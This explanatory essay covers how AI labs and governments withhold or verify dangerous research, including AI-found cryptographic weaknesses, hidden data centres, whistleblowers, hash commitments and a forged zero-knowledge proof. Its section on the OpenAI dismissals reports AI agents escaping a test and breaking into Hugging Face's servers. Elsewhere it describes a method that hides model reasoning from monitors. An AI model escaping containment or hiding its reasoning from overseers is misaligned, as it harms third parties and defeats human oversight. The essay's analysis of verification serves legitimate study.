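On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and that it was unrelated to the lattice papers. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The centre kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Outsiders judging only by that timetable would have concluded that there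 had been no discovery.

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their plans much more. In their joint statement of 5 December, they said they were bringing forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, and rebuilding their systems costs money, so their new schedule is better evidence of concern than another warning would be. It doesn't show that an attack is close, because both labs are obvious targets for foreign spies, who can record encrypted traffic now and decode it years later.

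Outsiders learned about the new schedule from the statement, though they might have detected part of it earlier. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers openly agree on an algorithm, so anyone can check which algorithms a company's public site accepts. But Whitehouse said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so a lab that quietly adopted it would not stand out. Outsiders also couldn't see the lab's internal systems, which matter more.

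A lab's products can also reveal what it is withholding. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a public model suddenly refused questions about one algorithm but answered them about all the others, customers could guess that the algorithm worried its developer. Blocking a broad range of questions would make that algorithm harder to identify, but would also hinder legitimate work.

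Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, quickly endorsed the NSA's guidance. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, promised to move all its products and internal systems by 2027, and Google and Mozilla sped up their plans. Outsiders can learn little about the weaknesses from most of these responses, since the warning gave even companies that knew nothing about them a reason to act. The warning also made it harder to detect anyone else with the secret. A foreign government that abruptly replaced its elliptic curves would have attracted attention before 2 December, but now it would seem to be following sound advice.

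### Did OpenAI find it separately?

Anthropic and OpenAI say that their researchers found the weaknesses "separately". However, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), a press account of the New York Times report, says that OpenAI "largely reproduced" Anthropic's result, and Tangermann's account of the same report says that OpenAI managed to replicate it.

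These accounts may not conflict. OpenAI could have reached the same result a month later without seeing Anthropic's work, and a reporter who knew the order of events might well call that reproducing it. But OpenAI might also have heard from officials, or from gossip between the labs, that a weakness existed, and gone looking for it. Its researchers would still have worked separately, but with the great advantage of knowing there was something to find. The companies are not publishing exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

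The difference matters for estimating how long secrecy can protect a result. American academics needed about six years to match Ellis's idea and four to match Cocks's system. Biham and Shamir rediscovered IBM's technique well over a decade later. If OpenAI really had no hint, it matched Anthropic in about a month. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but AI makes it much easier for a second group to try the same problem, and one of Reuters's sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Withholding the result might then protect it for months, which could be enough time to fix the most important systems but not the whole internet.

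The severity of the weaknesses is also unclear. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The New York Times's sources insisted that the threat was more than theoretical. Outsiders also don't know whether someone else found the weaknesses first. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", but his centre is part of GCHQ and heard about it from the Americans, so he was poorly placed to say what the NSA had known. According to the New York Times, the NSA had spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and kept the results secret.

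### How far this was reciprocal restraint

Both labs found something dangerous, did not publish it, and reportedly stopped work, as parties to a pact to withhold might have done. But there is little sign that either held back because it believed the other was doing the same.

The reported dates suggest the opposite. If Anthropic paused in October and OpenAI reached its result in November, OpenAI was still doing the work during part of Anthropic's pause. Anthropic didn't resume in response, though it may not have known, since each lab was reporting to the government. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. A lab following a strict rule of reciprocity would have wanted to know what its rival was doing during the pause.

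A government request is a simpler explanation. According to the New York Times, the NSA asked both labs to halt their research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The labs had good reason to agree, because in June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to shut off its two most capable models, and the order took effect within hours. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that this amounts to a secret regulatory regime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this area.

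The labs also had little to gain by publishing. Their systems and customers depend on the cryptography in question, and a lab that published a way to break it would have faced lawsuits and public fury. Unlike the lone defector in the earlier model, a lab that published while the others stayed silent would probably have been worse off, so the labs' silence is poor evidence of how they would behave if publishing benefited them.

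The arrangement is closest to the duty to report privately. The NSA receives both labs' reports and can compare them, so if Anthropic describes a weakness and OpenAI describes the same one a month later, the agency learns that others can find it. But the agency sees only what the labs choose to send, and neither lab can check that the other has stopped. Reuters's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused, while VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had.

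Whether there was a pause at all is disputed. The NSA told the New York Times that it wasn't "slowing down advances in technology" but working with the labs to defend against the threat while continuing research that helps national security. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) also reports that the agency objected to accounts that it had asked for a pause. Both versions could be accurate if most researchers have stopped and a small supervised team has carried on. In that case the labs have moved the research somewhere even fewer people can see it, rather than abstaining from it.

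Labs in other countries have made no comparable promise. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar but milder point, writing that American labs are not the only research labs. A Chinese lab that found the weakness would have no reason to report it to Washington, and its own government might ask it to keep quiet.

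## Computing power, staff and informants

A small team can do research in secret, but it still needs computers, and other people may know what it is doing. Lab B can therefore watch lab A's chips, buildings, electricity use and staff. This is a good way to find a large training run but a poor way to find a new method, which may need only a few chips and people.

### Following the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that an international agreement could track every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

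Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the large data centres it has catalogued hold only 15 per cent of the total.

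Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. This limits the size of the largest hidden cluster only very loosely, because a cluster containing all the missing chips would be among the largest in the world. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre by computing power, equal to about 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). Most of the missing chips are probably scattered among ordinary buyers, but sales records alone can't confirm that.

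B could also look at other purchases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so the records of companies that supply them could reveal an undeclared site.

### Finding the building

Analysts recognise a large data centre from above mainly by its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes combining satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. Sometimes the analysts start with only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found a large area of newly cleared land there and confirmed the discovery by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. An owner who wanted to hide a data centre could choose an unfamiliar design.

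The table shows how quickly the visible signs of a facility disappear as it shrinks. It is based on Koopmanschap and Barten and on Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

| Size in H100s | Power | Visible from outside | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | A very large cooling plant | Probably, though a determined owner might hide it |
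| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers on a fairly small building | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Hardly ever |

The 10-megawatt boundary rests on a single public analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's data-centre classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

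Electricity records can help reveal a hidden AI site because a data centre, unlike most commercial buildings, draws much the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 of them, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, so a hidden AI site could pass for a small mine. B would also need the utility's records, which a rival government might not hand over.

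Smaller sites also have more innocent lookalikes. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1 per cent of them, they would have to visit at most 13 innocent sites with a 10-megawatt threshold, but 100 to 300 with a 0.1-megawatt threshold.

All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might power a secret site without using the public grid. A site could also be under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) looks at heat, sound and visual surveillance as ways to find one. According to the paper,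 nobody had seriously investigated the question before. It is unclear whether such sites could train the largest models.

More efficient chips will make computing sites easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a site that needs 10 megawatts with this year's chips would need about 4 with chips bought two years later, making it too small for satellite analysts to spot reliably.

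### What a hidden site could do

Whether these limits matter depends on what an agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Two other proposals set the threshold at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a hidden site ran its chips at 40 per cent of that speed, it would reach the two limits in the following times.

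| Hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 10 months |

Satellites would therefore be a reasonable safeguard for the higher limit, since only a very large hidden site could break it soon enough to be useful. A shipping container of chips could break the lower limit within a year. Governments may still want the lower limit, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model.

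### Why ideas are harder to find

Research can need far less computing power than even the lower limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or roughly 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

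A could test the cheap training method without a secret building. If it owned a million H100s and used eight of them for the test, neither a satellite nor an electricity meter would show anything unusual. To detect the test, an inspector would have to know what each job in the data centre was for.

However, a test on eight chips may not settle whether the method works. Researchers in industry say that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at large scale. A may therefore need a big training run to check the method, and will need one to get much use out of it.

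Scher suggests that inspectors exploit this by checking the code for large training runs for methods that nobody has seen before. Under a pact to abstain, A could still discover the method in secret but would risk exposure by using it on a monitored cluster. The same review could help enforce a pact to share, since an unfamiliar method in A's code would be one it hadn't disclosed. The review wouldn't help if A also had a large hidden cluster.

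### What staff moves reveal

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can push frontier AI forward. That is few enough to follow individually. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In the last year of the data, 25 per cent of those who left went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

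About 60 per cent of the leavers therefore joined three direct rivals. They may owe their old employer confidentiality, but they still know which ideas worked. A former OpenAI researcher has said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. B might infer from a new recruit's choice of experiments that A has a promising method, even if the recruit never describes it.

Staff records can also supply an innocent explanation for missing papers. DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes, had 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left the company. DeepMind has reassigned most of the original authors to other projects. If that group stopped publishing, B wouldn't need to assume a secret project to explain it.

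Zeki found a net loss for DeepMind in language models and related systems because specialists in them made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and only 15.6 per cent of joiners. These percentages don't show whether the number of specialists fell. If DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, then for every 100 leavers it lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31. An analyst who took the percentages for headcounts might then wrongly conclude that DeepMind was giving up its main line of research.

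Departures are an even weaker sign of how much a lab withholds. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says DeepMind's position worsened as it tightened its publication rules, which may have made it less attractive to researchers. But current and former staff also mentioned low morale, rivals' cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. A researcher who joins a secret project may also not change employer or update a public profile.

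The draft treaty would allow inspectors to interview people who used to do the banned research and to track their employment. Its precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work as an alternative to selling their weapons skills. AI researchers would have less reason to cooperate with an agreement that provided only for monitoring them.

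### Leaks, spies and informants

People inside a lab can reveal an idea that leaves no physical trace. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used a method called recurrent depth. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the method makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor, because part of its reasoning takes place outside ordinary language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the story had caused undue alarm, because the company had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to give more details later.

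Outsiders learned about an unpublished method from the leak before OpenAI released the model, which they hadn't been able to do from any of the indirect indicators. But they couldn't tell how far OpenAI had taken the method. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The leak didn't include enough detail to establish whether it had.

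Other insiders speak openly but in more general terms. Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 after working on pre-training there and at OpenAI for three years. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the resignation letter had more than 100 million views within days. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that lawmakers called for new rules after the researcher warned that AI might escape human control. Such a warning is good evidence that an insider is worried, but B couldn't use it to tell whether A had a particular training method.

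Spies can look for the particular method. Soviet agents got Britain's report on the atomic bomb to Moscow months before Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin about the missing papers. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert AI projects. Scher and Thiergart think governments could put human sources to use within a year. But a spy well enough placed to confirm that A has the method could probably steal it too.

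Whistleblowers can report a breach without working for a rival. To encourage them, Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US financial regulator. The regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The chance of exposure depends heavily on the size of the project. Suppose each person who knows about A's secret work has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any round, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance of exposure is 63 per cent, as with Stigler's secret discounts. If 12 know, it is about 11 per cent, which was just enough to deter A in the earlier example. A smaller team would be less likely to be exposed, although it might take longer to find anything.

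### What employees say about unpublished safety research

Several current and former employees have said that labs withhold some of their safety research. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish work about the risks of highly capable AI. He also said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company considered appropriate to publish. Calvin French-Owen, another former employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished.

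Other accounts are less clear-cut. One former OpenAI policy researcher said that, over several years, it had become harder to get approval to publish, especially for work that described a problem without offering a solution. A former member of technical staff remembered that the company's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in 2023 and the other in 2025, said that the company gave people a lot of freedom but didn't publish everything, partly because writing papers takes time from other work.

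The Financial Times reported that new rules at Google DeepMind made it harder to publish studies that might expose weaknesses in its products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

This evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, and some of it is years old. People who left a lab unhappy may be more willing to talk, while current employees have a reason to be polite about their employer. None of the accounts identifies a specific important result that a lab withheld. They make it very likely that unpublished safety research exists, but they can't show how much there is or how much of it would help other labs. Much of it may be minor work that nobody found time to write up.

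### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether insiders would keep talking. In July, a group of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

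OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR.

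The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the company had given Wang that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT staff to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.

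All three deny leaking the Astra story, which they say damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also say that abruptly dismissing people for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier leaves everyone at OpenAI "guessing where the line is."

Both sides agree that the dispute involved sensitive information, but they disagree about whether the researchers had permission to handle it as they did. Outsiders can't settle that without seeing the relevant policies and messages. OpenAI may have had good grounds for removing the researchers that it can't publish without revealing more confidential material. It may also have used ordinary rules to remove people whose contacts had become inconvenient.

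Whoever is right, fewer employees will talk to an outside evaluator if they come to think they could lose their jobs for it. In the example above, halving each person's chance of reporting a breach would let A double its secret team from 12 to 24 without a greater risk of exposure. It is unknown how much the dismissals have changed people's willingness to speak. The three researchers' letter is evidence that they fear such an effect, but they were no longer inside to observe it.

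A pact to withhold dangerous results depends on employees keeping them secret, but a pact not to do certain research may depend on an employee reporting violations. A lab in both pacts would need rules that let its staff tell an inspector about forbidden work without telling the public how to repeat it. The dismissed researchers ask for something similar when they urge OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety groups.

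### Why a lab or a government may refuse inspectors

A could reduce B's dependence on informants by letting inspectors in, but A may refuse even if it is keeping the pact. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and the states arm themselves instead. The paper applies this argument to Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

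Exposing secrets through inspections also makes cheating more tempting, because the pact is worth less to keep. In the earlier example, if each side loses one point a round this way, the required detection probability doubles from 11 to 22 per cent. B then needs closer inspections, which may expose still more.

Their argument fits AI methods very well, because an inspector who reads A's training method can remember it and use it elsewhere, whereas counting missiles doesn't give an inspector a missile. The argument applies less strongly to counting chips, which reveals how much computing power A has but not what A knows. It also fits governments better than companies, because a company usually fears losing trade secrets rather than a military attack. A company's own government can also force it to admit inspectors, so two American labs have options that the United States and China don't.

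In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why some technologies with both civilian and military uses are much harder to control than others. They consider how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the two uses look alike, and a close look reveals a lot about unrelated activities when the technology is deeply integrated. Agreements are least likely when both problems are present.

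AI research generally has both. The same chips and training methods can improve a customer-service assistant and a program for breaking into networks, and companies use them throughout their businesses. A very large cluster is easier to control, because inspectors can recognise it by its size and restrict it whatever its purpose. A narrow ban, such as one on finding attacks against common codes, would still be hard to enforce, because testing a code's security involves much the same work as trying to break it. Vaynman and Volpe's theory applies less to a pact between companies to share research, which need not restrict any military use.

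### Proposals to verify a ban on research

Much of the literature on AI agreements concentrates on data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Scher deals more directly with research and lists 28 measures that could help verify a ban, though some of them are preventive and others aren't ready to use.

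Scher favours automated checks for known labs. An AI system could read all of a lab's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found banned research, which would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. But B would have to trust that A had submitted all its code and that the AI system was reliable. Human inspectors could also work inside the labs full time, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. A cheaper measure would be for at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no banned work was taking place, though Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent cheat.

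Inspectors might also demand access at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request such inspections of any site in another member state, which that state cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. Even a right this broad may do little if governments are reluctant to use it.

Scher's measures also include official review of papers before publication. This could stop a dangerous result from spreading, but like any limit on publishing, it would make labs' work harder to monitor. More intrusive measures, such as monitoring employees' devices, could leak secrets or help a government suppress legitimate research and political opponents.

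Scher informally estimates that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Most people and companies would obey the law or lose their funding. A government that runs its own secret project is a harder case, especially once AI systems can do most of the research. It would then need few human researchers, so B would have fewer potential informants.

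## Showing others what has been withheld without publishing it

Even an honest lab may turn inspectors away to protect its secrets. But lab A may want others to believe that it has the cheap training method, either to get credit for its restraint or to warn them of a danger. It can post a dated cryptographic commitment to the text, prove cryptographically that it has a result with certain properties, or show the result in confidence to someone others trust.

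### Fixing a date with a hash

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and the same text always gives the same string. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. "Hello" with a capital H gives a string beginning 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that produce the same string.

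Suppose Lab A finds its cheap training method in March. It describes the method in a file, adds a long run of random characters, and prints the file's hash in a newspaper as a cryptographic commitment. In June, Lab A opens the commitment by publishing the file. Lab B computes the file's hash, sees that it matches the one in the newspaper, and knows that the file existed in March.

The random characters prevent guessing because someone who guesses the text but not the characters gets a different hash. Charles Hoskinson evidently left them out when he hashed the title of Anthropic's lattice paper, which is why someone else could guess it.

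Until A opens the commitment, B learns almost nothing from it, since the file could contain anything. Even afterwards, B knows only that the text existed in March, not that A wrote it or that the method worked. A could also commit to 50 untested ideas and open only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, B could insist that A number its commitments and open all of them by an agreed date.

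Anthropic has used commitments for software flaws. It reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 per cent of them were still unpatched, so Anthropic considered it irresponsible to describe them. For many of them, according to Anthropic's *Securing critical software for the AI era*, it posted a hash of the details and promised to reveal the details after a fix. Readers will then be able to check that Anthropic knew about a particular flaw when it said it did. Until a flaw's details are revealed, they have to take Anthropic's word that the hash stands for a real flaw.

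A commitment can also protect a researcher's priority, as delayed printing was meant to do for the fission papers in 1939, and it doesn't depend on a journal's cooperation.

### Proving that a result exists

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can immediately convince another that a claim is true. Suppose a woman says she can tell apart two pens that look identical to her friend. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If she is bluffing, she will be right half the time by luck, but her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend can be confident that the pens differ, but he still doesn't know how they differ.

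Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs in the mid-1980s and can construct one for any proof that someone can verify. Many modern versions need no back-and-forth. The prover runs a public program on a secret input, then publishes the output with evidence that the program produced it. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes a program that adds two secret numbers. A reader learns that the total is 5 but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. A lab could use a program that checks whether a secret file contains the result the lab claims to have.

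### Google's experiment

In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, found a way to cut the computing resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography about tenfold. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, recalls publishing similar improvements without trouble, but this time there was pushback. Gidney thought it unlikely that quantum computers could break real codes within years, but put the chance above 10 per cent, in which case some companies might not have replaced their cryptography in time. As a compromise, in March 2026 the team published the resources the attack would need, along with a zero-knowledge proof, but withheld the quantum circuits, the detailed lists of operations a quantum computer would carry out.

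An elliptic curve has a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. A bitcoin owner's secret key is a huge number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to compute the secret key from the public key, and most of that computation consists of adding points.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that an attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that largely determine the running time), or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. A machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish in 18 to 23 minutes, or in about half that time if it did the first part in advance. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes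 on average to record a transaction, so an attacker might be able to forge a payment while the real one was waiting. An earlier estimate had put the number of physical qubits nearly 20 times higher. No such machine exists yet. Bischoff puts the record, as of July 2026, at just under 100 logical qubits.

Google proved that it had two circuits for adding points on secp256k1, the curve bitcoin uses, within stated resource limits, but it didn't prove that it could break a key. One circuit used at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total, and gave the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs. The other passed the same kind of test with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

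If one addition takes G Toffoli gates, the whole attack takes

28 × (G + 3 × 2^16)

because it needs 28 additions, each with three lookups in a table of 2^16 points. This gives about 81 million gates for the first circuit and 64 million for the second, both within the published estimates. Outsiders could check this step themselves, since it uses standard methods.

The circuit doesn't have to be right every time, because an error rate of 1 per cent would make the attack fail at most 1 per cent of the time. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs would have less than a one in 10^39 chance of passing all 9,024 tests (0.99^9,024). Google also couldn't pick easy inputs, because the program generated them from the circuit itself. Changing one gate would have changed all the tests.

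The program also published a hash of each circuit, which committed Google to a particular file that it could reveal later. The hashes changed between two versions of the paper. The team said it had switched to a simpler way of computing them and had not changed the circuits, but outsiders can't confirm this from the hashes.

Babbush and colleagues had reasons both to disclose and to withhold. Attackers could use a detailed circuit, and it would take years to replace the cryptography it threatens. But if people overestimate the resources an attack needs, they may put off replacing it. The team also worried that unsupported figures could frighten people out of cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on public confidence. Security researchers usually give a vendor a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and often longer if the flaw is hard to fix, as the team argued was true in its case.

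In the blog post *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to use the same method. Two days later, the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) called it a reasonable approach in principle to a problem with no good precedent.

### How Trail of Bits forged a proof

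About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof for a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's. The circuit had 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. The proof passed Google's checks, although the circuit could not have run on a quantum computer.

Keegan Ryan and colleagues at the firm had found mistakes in the program that tested the secret circuit. The program accepted instructions with invalid code numbers, and some of these made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit really used about six million Toffoli gates. The program also let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output, so a circuit could erase a qubit at will. A real quantum circuit can't do this, because its gates must be reversible.

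The cryptography worked and correctly showed that Google's program had accepted the circuit, but the program should have rejected it. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Before the fix, anyone who found the mistakes could have "proved" a breakthrough that never happened. According to Trail of Bits, zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers rather than in scientific experts. The firm also credited Google's openness about its code for the discovery of the mistakes, so a lab that uses this method should publish its checking program and give outsiders time to attack it.

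### How long the circuits stayed secret

On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, with circuits that needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. The code was also public. Bischoff writes that Google's algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but two months after Google's announcement Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match it.

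*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to minimise a circuit's number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. A program checked each entry, and contestants could build on each other's circuits. By 26 July they had cut the score from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion, about half the score of Google's better circuit. The contest task was somewhat easier than Google's, so Long and colleagues also adapted the winning circuit for use in the full attack.

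| Circuit for adding two points | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

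In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the number of qubits to 835, although the full attack would then take about two billion gates.

Google's secret was unusually easy to work out. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a more compact way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, and multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of adding points. Gidney says the team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could make the connection, and that it didn't expect the secret to last the year. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) calls the outcome "unambiguous". That is too strong, because a result whose main idea hasn't already been published might stay secret for much longer.

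### Gidney's case for publishing

Gidney expects the method to fail in future even when no earlier paper gives the idea away, and makes three objections to it.

The first objection is that announcing a secret attracts attention. Few people work on quantum computing, so wide publicity could multiply the number working on a particular problem by a hundred. Gidney says the point-addition contest was a direct consequence of Google's paper, which supports the objection.

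Gidney also argues that knowing a problem can be solved makes it easier to solve. As a student, George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Schrottenloher had even more help, because Google had published the overall structure of the attack and how good the circuits were.

The last objection is that criminals and hostile governments could learn from a proof whom to threaten. Gidney thinks that if powerful quantum computers already existed, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources.

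Gidney concludes that the benefits of the proof were negligible and that "We should just publish openly." Defenders need to know what resources an attack requires, and with a published circuit they can check this and look for further improvements. But the proof gave defenders a figure they could check two months before Schrottenloher's circuits appeared. It is hard to say how much this helped, since many people would probably have believed Google without the proof.

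Anthropic's lattice papers show how useful open publication can be. Rumours that AI had secretly broken encryption had circulated for two weeks. A day after the papers came out, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) could report that the new attack would take vastly more steps than there are atoms in the universe. A zero-knowledge proof might also have established the number of steps, but cryptographers couldn't have used it to judge how much the method could be improved.

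### The case for saying nothing

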